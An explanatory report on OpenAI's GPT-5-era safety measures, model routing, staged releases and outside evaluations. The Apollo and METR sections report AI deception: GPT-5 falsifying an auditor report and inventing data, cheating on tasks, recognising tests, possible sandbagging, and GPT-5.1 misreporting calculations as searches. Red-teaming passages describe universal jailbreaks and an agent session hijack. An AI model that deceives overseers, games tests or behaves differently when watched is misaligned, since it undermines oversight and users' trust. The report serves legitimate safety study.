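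The following month, Altman said adults would get more freedom in ChatGPT but OpenAI would treat people in a mental health crisis "very differently" from others, as Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* (2025) reported. The company was also developing a system to estimate whether a user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), people whose age remained uncertain would get the more protected version, and adults could verify their age. Age checks may answer some complaints about being treated as a child, but they do not help an adult whose ordinary sadness the system mistakes for a crisis.

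OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model many of the protesters had wanted to keep, in February 2026, but complaints about silent switching returned that August. In the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, one subscriber who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol reported receiving answers from a GPT-5.5 mini model while the label still showed Sol. OpenAI replied that account activity could temporarily limit access to some models, even for paid subscribers, and declined to give details of its checks. Nothing in the thread suggests that emotional content caused the switch. If the report was accurate, users may not be able to rely on the label to know which model answered.

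### Switching for cyber risk

In February 2026 OpenAI applied a similar rule to Codex, its coding tool. Fortune (2026) reported that the tool's new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, meaning that the company believed it could enable real harm. OpenAI used automated monitors to look for suspicious activity. When they flagged a request, the less capable GPT-5.2 answered it, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). After repeated flags, GPT-5.2 could answer every request from that account until the restriction lapsed or the user resolved the flags through Trusted Access, OpenAI's programme for people doing legitimate security work.

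In conversations about distress, OpenAI wanted a model that would answer with more care, while in Codex it wanted one less able to do damage. Codex users also received a notice in the product and could see the model's name in their logs, so they knew about the decision even if they objected to it.

OpenAI gave users more control over model switching with GPT-5.6, which it released in July. Some requests involving cybersecurity or biology now go through an additional check, which can delay the answer. While waiting, the user may see an offer to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI says the retry is optional and that this control "will not silently switch models". It planned the same arrangement for ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that the new safeguards were deliberately cautious, so it offered the option to reduce the burden on legitimate users.

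The additional checks can still affect unrelated work. After an account sends many risky requests, OpenAI may check every request from that account to the larger GPT-5.6 models, and activity in Codex can count against the same account in ChatGPT. But the user decides whether to wait for the original model or accept a weaker one. Users had no such choice under the 2025 rule for distress, and it would be difficult to offer one to somebody in the middle of a crisis.

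### Safety switching since September 2026

OpenAI ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro on 14 September 2026, but wrote that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". OpenAI did not specify in the release note which conversations trigger a switch, which model answers them, or whether ChatGPT notifies the user.

The October 2025 rule does not fill these gaps, because it sent sensitive conversations to the fast model and would make no difference to someone who had already selected Instant. The September 2026 exception appeared in a note about switching from Instant to Thinking, which may mean some sensitive messages go to a reasoning model again.

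OpenAI's help page repeated the exception in October but no longer included it in November. The November version also omits the explanation that Instant does not switch for complex requests, so OpenAI may only have been shortening the page. The omission is weak evidence that safety switching has ended, and the September release note remains the clearest statement that it continues.

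## Safety tests and safeguards at the release of GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, its safeguards were the training of the models and the systems that monitored their use. ChatGPT did not switch between models for safety reasons at that time. OpenAI tested the fast model and the reasoning model separately and treated them differently, so the router's choice of model also affected an answer's likely accuracy and the safeguards that applied to it.

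### High capability in biology, as a precaution

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tracks AI abilities that could lead to severe harm. A model reaches the High level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 Thinking could do so, but it treated the model as High in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that level so that they would be ready when a model clearly needed them.

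OpenAI had made the same decision shortly before for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. *Risky Business*, an analysis from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cited that decision as an example for other developers to follow. The alternative is to wait for proof, which might come from an attack. But acting early may mean that virology students and other legitimate users get more guarded answers. It also makes the "High" label less informative, because it can describe either a dangerous model or one that OpenAI could not rule out as dangerous.

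OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking as High, but not the fast model. Free users had previously been able to request only small reasoning models. The router could now give anyone who signed in an answer from GPT-5 Thinking, so the safeguards had to work for people OpenAI knew very little about.

### Layers of protection

OpenAI's defence against biological misuse began with threat modelling, which means working out who might try to cause harm, which steps they would need help with, and which information matters most. For example, help with a failed laboratory procedure might give a would-be attacker something they lack, unlike a general account of how viruses spread, which textbooks already provide.

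The next layer was training the model to leave dangerous detail out of its answers. After that came classifiers and reasoning monitors, which OpenAI described as always on. The classifiers can quickly pick out text related to biology. A reasoning monitor is a language model that works through whether the content breaks a written policy, which takes longer but handles unclear cases better. The last layer was account enforcement, through which OpenAI could ban people who kept trying to obtain forbidden material.

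Several imperfect layers can be much stronger than one. If a model gave a dangerous answer to 1 in 100 attacks and the monitors missed 1 in 10 of those answers (both rates are hypothetical), only 1 attack in 1,000 would succeed. This assumes that the layers fail independently, but an attacker will look for a disguised request that fools both the model and the monitors. Enforcement makes that search riskier, because each failed attempt can count against the attacker's account.

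### Red-teaming by the UK AI Security Institute

In its launch post, OpenAI reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Its partners in this work included two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published five weeks later, describes what the British institute did.

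UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways to get past the safeguards that work for many different requests. OpenAI gave the testers far more access than an ordinary attacker would have. They could use prototypes of the safeguards and "helpful-only" models with certain guardrails removed, and they could read OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the monitors' reasoning. During the tests, OpenAI also turned off its system for banning accounts. The teams met about once a week, and UK AISI attacked the safeguards again after OpenAI strengthened them.

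The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the weaknesses were in how OpenAI had configured the product, and they let malicious content pass in or out without triggering moderation. Tests of the model alone would have missed these. OpenAI fixed the configuration, retrained some classifiers and improved its monitors against the jailbreaks the institute had found.

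According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of the testing. The testers could still find universal attacks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. This is good evidence that the safeguards had improved, but it also means they depended heavily on OpenAI noticing and acting on the flags. UK AISI confirmed the collaboration but referred readers to OpenAI's post for details.

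The figure of 5,000 hours measures the effort spent on testing, about two and a half years of full-time work for one person, but not what the testing found. OpenAI's two posts also describe the hours differently. In August the company associated them with CAISI and UK AISI, while in September it spread them over three testing campaigns that complemented UK AISI's work. The September post's detailed example of CAISI's testing concerns ChatGPT Agent. CAISI found a way to take control of the computer session the agent was using. It worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

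### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI had trained earlier models, including o3, mainly to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. The weakness of this method is that the decision depends on what the user appears to want. The OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about the electrical equipment needed to set off a firework compound from a distance. o3 answered in full, with specifications, when the question was phrased like an engineering exercise, but refused outright to give the same information when the wording was slightly blunter.

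Many questions in biology and computer security are dual-use, with both legitimate and harmful applications. A model that can only comply or refuse must either turn away students and professionals or give everyone the dangerous detail. With safe completion, the model bases its decision on the content of the answer instead of the user's intentions. In response to the firework question, GPT-5 declined to give specifications, explained why, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for an equipment supplier.

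OpenAI trained this behaviour in two stages. In the first, the model learned from examples in which it consulted a written safety policy and chose among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers a reason and alternatives. The second stage was reinforcement learning. A grading model gave each answer a score for safety, *s*, and one for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward was their product:

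*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer can count as helpful because it does what the user asked or because it serves the user's broader interests, for instance by suggesting a safe alternative. Invented scores for a risky question show what the formula encourages:

| Answer | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
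| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General explanation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| General explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Under refusal training, the bare refusal could earn full marks. Here it earns almost nothing, so training favors the most useful answer that is still safe. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy. But the last row shows that when the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, a small violation can increase the reward if it makes the answer sufficiently more helpful.

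OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing, which is now based on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm rather than whether the user is seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. ChatGPT may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a usable guide. If a user says they intend to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even information that it could otherwise provide.

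### Did safe completions work?

o3 and GPT-5 Thinking differ in many ways besides their safety training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the new training. Yuan and colleagues therefore also trained two versions of a smaller model, similar to o4-mini, that differed only in their safety training. They tested all four models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each, and had a reasoning model grade the answers.

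In the controlled comparison, safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left overall safety about the same on harmless and malicious prompts. In the production models, GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points for dual-use prompts and 10 for malicious ones. The gain for malicious prompts was larger than in the controlled comparison, and much of it probably came from GPT-5's other improvements.

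The one setback was on malicious prompts about illegal activity, where the controlled model with safe completions broke the rules slightly more often than the one trained to refuse. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor, the kind the reward formula allows.

Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled test. This sounds alarming but mostly reflects the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with useful safety information a higher one. A model trained to explain its refusals was bound to do better. The ratings by people are more convincing because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy or know which model had written each answer. Three to five of them judged each pair of answers to prompts about illicit behaviour:

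| Comparison | Answers rated safe | More helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: safe completions against refusals | 90% against 87% | 53% against 30%, the rest ties |
| Released models: GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | 90% against 85% | 56% against 32%, the rest ties |

Human reviewers found the new answers clearly more useful and slightly safer. GPT-5 Thinking also halved the share of answers in the worst category, "unsafe". But reviewers still placed about one answer in ten on the unsafe side of the scale. This rate does not represent ordinary use, because OpenAI had chosen prompts on a difficult subject.

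Yuan and colleagues ran a separate test on 620 prompts related to biological risk, the area in which OpenAI had classified the model as High. In the controlled pair, safe completions made answers more helpful but no safer. GPT-5 Thinking was considerably safer than o3, and its failures were milder, with 14.7% of its unsafe answers carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The controlled result suggests that safe completions alone do not explain this improvement, and it is a good argument for also having monitors.

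The idea has since spread, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that aims for safe and informative answers instead of bare refusals. Its own method strictly separates requests that a model answers from those it refuses, and tries only to make the refusals more constructive. That approach would avoid the trade-off in the last row of the table of invented scores, but dual-use requests would still be difficult to judge.

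### The launch figures and the models behind them

All the GPT-5 models used safe completions, but OpenAI's best-known safety figures from the launch describe different models and compare them with different predecessors:

| What OpenAI measured | Earlier model | GPT-5 | Model described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a factual error | GPT-4o | About 45% fewer | Fast model |
| Responses with a factual error | o3 | About 80% fewer | GPT-5 Thinking |
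| Deceptive responses | o3: 4.8% | 2.1% | GPT-5 Thinking |
| Confident answers about images that were missing | o3: 86.7% | 9% | GPT-5 Thinking |
| Sycophantic replies | Apparently GPT-4o: 14.5% | Under 6% | Probably the fast model |

OpenAI measured factual errors with web search turned on, using anonymised prompts typical of ChatGPT. On two public tests of long factual answers, GPT-5 Thinking also made about one-sixth as many errors as o3. The 45% and 80% figures have different baselines, so they do not show how much more accurate GPT-5 Thinking was than the fast model. Neither figure covers a subscriber who had always used o3 and now got a fast answer from the router.

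OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, for example by claiming to have run a tool that it had not used. Training can encourage this if it rewards a model for appearing to finish a task. OpenAI tested for deception by removing the images from questions about charts, so that the honest response was to point out that the image was missing. The 2.1% figure, about one in 48 responses that used reasoning, comes from a large set of conversations typical of ChatGPT, so it reflects everyday use more closely.

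Sycophancy became a sensitive subject in spring 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on examples that would normally lead a model to agree too readily, and taught it not to. OpenAI wrote its test prompts to provoke flattery, so flattery should have been less common in ordinary use than in the tests.

Under the router, most free users received no reasoning on a given day, so the improvements over o3 did not apply to the answers they got. None of the headline figures covers the mini models that answered once a user reached the usage limit. The High safeguards in biology applied to the reasoning model, which made sense because it could do more damage, even though few people used it.

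### METR and Apollo Research

Before GPT-5 Thinking was released, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, assessed whether the model, or others that OpenAI might soon develop from it, could escape human control. METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks by automating AI research or through "rogue replication", in which an AI system copies itself and keeps running without permission.

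A model could make such a test misleading by deliberately doing badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how the organisation checked for this by having another AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. The review indicated that GPT-5 was probably not holding back, but it also revealed many cases of cheating on the tasks. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to establish whether METR could trust its measurements. METR considered this a big step forward in assessing the risk of losing control, but expected the approach to need considerable work as models became more capable.

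The evaluation was only partly independent. METR relied on OpenAI for access to the model's reasoning and for the answers to the checklist, which were an important part of METR's argument. METR also redacted some of the report. Sato, who worked on the evaluation, said the omissions were details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context around an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said none of them affected the conclusions, but readers could not check the omitted evidence.

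Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deceptive behaviour by AI systems, tested GPT-5 in 24 artificial situations. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model acted covertly 2.46% of the time, about half of o3's 5.12%. A helpful-only version of GPT-5 did so 28.36% of the time, which suggests that safety training made a large difference.

Despite the average, GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one test. The model had to report measurements to an auditor, and honest figures would have led regulators to close the organisation it worked for. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of attempts, and in 21% when its instructions stressed that nothing mattered except its goal. For o3, the rates were 0% and 1%. In one case, GPT-5 invented a backup refrigerator and a temperature reading for it. The test resembles the work of a company's automated agent more than an ordinary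 ChatGPT conversation, but it shows that an emphatic instruction could make the model less honest.

Apollo Research also found that GPT-5 often recognised the tests. It reasoned about how someone would grade its behaviour in 48% of attempts, and in 14% it realised that the test concerned its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers and users intend). The system card had reported that GPT-5 deceived less when it noticed a test. Apollo Research withdrew that interpretation after improving its analysis and finding that differences between the situations explained the pattern. It still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in tests than elsewhere.

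Measured deception rates also depend heavily on how deception is defined. When Apollo Research applied a stricter definition to an impossible coding task in the reanalysis, GPT-5's deception rate fell from 57% to 2.1%.

### What later use confirmed

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released with GPT-5.2 in December, reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking deceived users in 1.6% of responses in real use, slightly less often than GPT-5 and significantly less often than GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had therefore not improved on GPT-5. GPT-5.2 was also initially more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images, partly because some prompts required only a number and the model followed that instruction too strictly.

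These rates come from monitors that read the models' reasoning, so they can miss deception that the reasoning does not reveal. In April 2026 OpenAI added an analysis that found GPT-5.2's reasoning somewhat less informative to a monitor than GPT-5's. Flaws in the tests may explain some of that decline, but OpenAI also found apparently genuine cases in which the model underperformed without leaving a sign. A small drop in the measured deception rate from one model to the next may therefore partly reflect a change in what the monitor could detect.

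Evidence on factual errors is thinner but consistent with the launch claims. According to Aigazine, a secondary source for OpenAI's December results, 7.3% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses contained at least one major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. If these figures are right, GPT-5.1 again did slightly worse than GPT-5.

The sycophancy figure OpenAI reported at launch applied to a version of GPT-5 that people used for only about a week, before the company made the model's personality warmer. In later work on responses to distress, OpenAI found weaknesses in the August model that the main safety figures had not covered.

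In December, OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.2 Thinking as High in biology as a precaution. It still had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice the kind of help it feared, although it described the GPT-5.2 models as "on the cusp" of that ability.

### How well release tests predict behaviour

In 2026 OpenAI studied whether its pre-release tests had predicted how its models behaved after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four reasoning models, from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the newer model write a new one. They predicted that the newer model would misbehave after its release at the same rate as in these replies.

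For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. The difficult prompts that OpenAI uses in its system cards did so in only 7, little better than chance. Such prompts can still reveal rare and serious failures, but a better score on them is not a reliable sign that a model will behave better in daily use. This objection applies less to the launch figures for deception and factual errors, which came from prompts typical of ChatGPT, than to the sycophancy figure.

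Replaying conversations to predict misbehaviour also has limits. GPT-5.1 developed "calculator hacking", in which it used a web browser to do sums and presented this as a search. The method would have revealed the problem before GPT-5.1's release, but it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 when the real rate was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming nothing would change. The study also excluded fast models, business accounts and conversations with attached files. The method can easily miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

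The advantage of using replayed conversations is that models find them hard to distinguish from real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to judge, classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, whereas it recognised traditional tests almost every time. The concern Apollo Research had raised about GPT-5 was therefore even more pressing for its successors, and OpenAI has acknowledged that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

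By the summer of 2026, outside testers had better access to OpenAI's models but found them harder to measure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual guardrails. METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, but the estimate depended heavily on how METR chose to treat the results. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. Determined experts could still get past the safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that UK AISI's testers had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT.

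## Whether staged access to reasoning models ended

OpenAI temporarily gave up some, but not all, of the ways it could stage the release of its reasoning models. It seemed to have stopped staging releases altogether because GPT-5 began to reach free users and subscribers on the same day. Staging matters because tests before a release miss some faults, and without it more people receive a new model before its developer has seen it in use.

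### Five ways to stage access

A company can stage access by date, releasing a model to some people before others. It can stage by tier, keeping a model for its more expensive plans, or by quantity, offering everyone the model but letting some people send it far more messages. It can stage by model size, giving people who pay less a smaller model from the same family. It can also vet organisations one by one, based on who they are and what they want the model for.

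These methods offer very different levels of protection. A delay gives the developer time to find a dangerous flaw, and vetting also keeps unapproved users away from the model during that time. A message limit does much less, because someone looking for a piece of forbidden information may need only one good answer. A smaller model reduces the risk only if it is less able to do harm. A plan that anyone can join for $20 a month offers little protection, because it excludes only people who won't pay.

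Some models never reach the free tier. Free users did not get o3 before GPT-5 replaced it, and they never got GPT-5 pro. This is closer to selling different models at different prices than to staged access, which implies that others get the model later. But free users may eventually get similar abilities from a successor, so a permanent difference can be hard to distinguish from a long delay.

### The releases from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

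Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes and mark the start of a rollout. Many accounts received the model later.

| Release | Plus and higher plans | Free plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025, with Enterprise and Edu due a week later; GPT-5 pro only for Pro and Team | 7 August 2025, with full reasoning possibly some days later |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025; GPT-5.1 Pro for Pro on 19 November | After paying users, no date given |
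| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | After paying users; Instant by default, Thinking on request |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini on 18 March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May 2026 | 5 May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | Sol on 9 July 2026, after a preview for selected companies from 26 June | Luna, a smaller model, in the week of 6 August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Within days of 3 September 2026, when selected organisations received it | Not included |
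| GPT-6 in ordinary chat | Sol on 7 October 2026 | Luna on 8 October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026, in Work and Codex | Not included |

TestingCatalog (2025) gives the order for GPT-5.2, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the plans for GPT-6.2. In July 2026, OpenAI added Work, an agent for long tasks, to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, Business subscribers could also use GPT-6.2 in Work and Codex by November, but their ordinary chats stayed on GPT-6.

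Subscribers do not all get access first, either. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, an update for Work and Codex, to Pro users on 29 September and to Plus users afterwards. In November 2025 it included Go subscribers in the paying group that received GPT-5.1 first, but by March 2026 it was giving them the same small reasoning model as free users.

### The case that GPT-5 ended staging

Before GPT-5, free users got a small reasoning model more than four months after the first reasoning models were released, and they never got a large one. In August 2025 the wait for a large reasoning model fell to days. Altman's figures from 10 August, which put the share of free users using reasoning models on a given day at 7%, suggest that some free users had access to the large model by then.

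OpenAI said the remaining difference between free and paid access was usage volume, "as with GPT-4o". It was thus extending an arrangement it already had for its main fast model to reasoning. A free user with a hard question could get an answer from the same GPT-5 Thinking that served subscribers.

Free users continued to get reasoning models in later releases. They received GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking after paying users did. With GPT-5.2 they could still ask for Thinking, even though OpenAI had just ended automatic switching for them. For a little over seven months, until 18 March 2026, OpenAI apparently gave free users and Plus subscribers main reasoning models of the same size.

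The release of GPT-5 is also good evidence that OpenAI did not consider a staged release necessary to manage biological risks. The company treated GPT-5 Thinking as High in biology but offered it to hundreds of millions of people without a trial period for a smaller group. It relied on trained behaviour, monitors and bans instead.

### The case that staging continued

In August 2025, access still depended on a user's plan. Free users had far lower usage limits, and only the more expensive plans included GPT-5 pro. People who used ChatGPT without signing in did not get GPT-5 Instant until 22 October, eleven weeks after the launch.

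OpenAI again staged access by model size with GPT-5.4. Subscribers got GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March 2026, and on 18 March Free and Go users got GPT-5.4 mini, labelled "Thinking" in their menu. Subscribers also got GPT-5.4 mini, but only as a fallback after they had used up their allowance of the full model.

The gap was wider with the next family, GPT-5.6. OpenAI brought Sol to ChatGPT on 9 July but excluded Free, Go and signed-out users. Four weeks later, it announced that Luna would become the default for Free and Go. Engadget describes Luna as the smallest model in the family and notes that Terra, the middle one, was also closed to free accounts. OpenAI split access to GPT-6 in ordinary chat the same way in October, although free users were only a day behind.

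Free users were probably better off with each release, even though they remained behind subscribers. A smaller, cheaper model can match a stronger one from the previous generation. For example, OpenAI reported that Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. The gap between tiers matters for fairness, but the risk from misuse depends on what the free model can do in absolute terms.

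The claim that staging ended is therefore right in one important respect, but only from August 2025 until March 2026, when free users got the full reasoning model almost at once. The limits and the reserved variants remained, and the smaller models returned. OpenAI also began to use vetting for its most capable models, which it had not done with GPT-5.

### GPT-5.6 and the White House

A specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, came first. Çelebi (2026) reported on 30 April that OpenAI would give it to "critical cyber defenders" within days. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which could find many software flaws by itself, from the general public. Defenders who get such a model early can look for weaknesses and repair them before attackers have the same tool. This argument for early access is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, because nobody can distribute a fix for weaknesses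 in the human body.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI limited a whole family of general models to vetted customers. On 26 June it released Sol, Terra and Luna to about 20 companies through Codex and its service for developers. No ChatGPT subscription included them.

The US government had asked OpenAI to limit the release. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials reportedly believed that a slower release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release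 after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over which customers got access. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. TechSpot, drawing on The Information, reported that officials had to approve customers case by case. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also says that the government approved the companies. It adds that OpenAI had known it might need to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer or limit the number to about 20. This makes it more likely that government approval was required, since OpenAI would have had little reason to be surprised if it only had to share a list.

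Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order for a framework under which companies could choose to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI's cooperation may have been legally voluntary, but the government had just forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason not to refuse.

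Altman told employees that a limited preview was the best way to get the model to everyone soon, according to The Information. Publicly, OpenAI objected to making such a process the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and people who defend computer networks. Excluding network defenders is the hardest for the government to justify, because a hospital's security team that was not among the chosen companies got no head start.

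OpenAI also gave its own safety reason for a phased release. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below Critical, the level above High in its Preparedness Framework. The company added that no threshold can account for every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and that this uncertainty justified stronger safeguards and a slower initial release.

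The preview was a very small iterative deployment in which OpenAI wanted to learn whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work. Around 20 companies could report blocked requests from professional programmers, but they were a poor sample of the students, hobbyists and small firms who would use the model next.

*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites an Axios report that the White House cleared the wider launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. Subscribers began to receive Sol on 9 July, thirteen days after the selected companies. A large company might find and fix some serious flaws in that time, though many of its customers would probably take longer to install the fixes.

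It is unclear how long OpenAI would have waited without the request. Its explanation and Axios' reporting both suggest that it might have staged the release anyway, but included more customers.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next flagship model, Astra, raised the same concern more strongly. After internal tests, the company said on 7 August that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

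On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction.

Two days later, a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme received Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers and developers would follow "in the coming days". By 9 September OpenAI was offering Astra as a model for ChatGPT Voice on some plans, so at least some subscribers waited less than a week.

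OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions more tightly. It planned to give full access only to a small group of "alpha testers" responsible for protecting important infrastructure, including the US government and companies in its trusted access programme for cybersecurity, Fortune (2026) reported. Subscribers could therefore use Astra without its full cybersecurity functions. Staging access by function is more precise than holding back the whole model, because someone who wants help with a spreadsheet does not have to wait while OpenAI decides who can use the hacking tools.

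Astra was off by default in Enterprise workspaces at launch, according to 9to5Mac, so an administrator had to enable it. Administrators could restrict which websites and desktop applications it used, and OpenAI suggested that teams start with a limited configuration and expand it. For all users, OpenAI added monitoring that could pause a conversation if an agent seemed to have misread its instructions.

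The announcement in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* describes a rollout "in phases to everyone", but the ChatGPT plans it names are all paid. When GPT-6 came to free users in October, they received Luna.

### Safety, computing power or revenue

Larger models usually cost more to run, can do more damage and are worth more to customers. OpenAI might therefore give subscribers access first because it feared misuse, was short of computing power or wanted to sell subscriptions. Each of these motives would produce the same order of tiers. Releases of models that are expensive to run but pose little danger, or the reverse, are more informative.

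Developers pay a fifth as much for GPT-5.6 Luna as for Sol, so a shortage of computing power would be a weak reason to withhold Luna. But the June restriction covered all three models, and OpenAI had found that all three improved strongly on cybersecurity tests when they reasoned for longer. Concern about misuse, whether OpenAI's or the government's, explains the restriction much better than a shortage of computing power does.

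By contrast, OpenAI said in the same announcement that it planned to offer Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second, with access limited to some customers while it expanded capacity. These customers were buying speed, and the stated reason for the limit was a shortage of hardware. OpenAI also cited capacity as its reason for keeping GPT-4.5 on the Pro plan in August 2025 and for not giving Plus subscribers GPT-5 pro.

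GPT-5.2 shows that the usual practice of releasing a model to paying ChatGPT users first does little for safety. On the day those users began to get GPT-5.2, OpenAI also opened it to all developers, including the Pro version, TestingCatalog reported. A determined attacker who could not get the model on a free account could therefore pay for it as a developer. OpenAI may still have had good commercial or technical reasons to begin with subscribers.

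The price of each plan fits the division between Sol and Luna better than traceable payment does. A defender of the practice could reasonably argue that payment makes people easier to identify and bans harder to evade, since someone whose free account OpenAI has closed can open another without a new bank card. But Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month according to Engadget, also give OpenAI their payment details, and they received Luna along with free users. If traceable payment had been the main consideration, OpenAI could have given them Sol with a low limit.

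Vetting does not rule out a commercial motive either. Fortune reported that OpenAI saw sales of its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. The organisations that most need protection may also be excellent customers. It would be reassuring if OpenAI had admitted defenders who could pay little, such as volunteers who maintain widely used free software, and turned away large customers with no role in security. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

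The most convincing sign of a safety motive is a restriction that hurts the company's own interests. OpenAI gained no subscribers by pausing its own staff's work with Astra in August, and it earned nothing from GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT while the preview lasted. By contrast, the $500-a-month Pro plan introduced in September, the only Pro plan with a faster version of Astra, is plainly a way to sell scarce capacity.

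The four-week gap between Sol's arrival for subscribers and Luna's for free users is harder to explain. The White House had already cleared the wider launch, Luna was cheap, and OpenAI gave no reason in its notes. OpenAI may have needed time to adapt the model for everyday chat, or lacked the computing power to serve a much larger group. It may also have wanted subscribers to have the new generation to themselves for a while.

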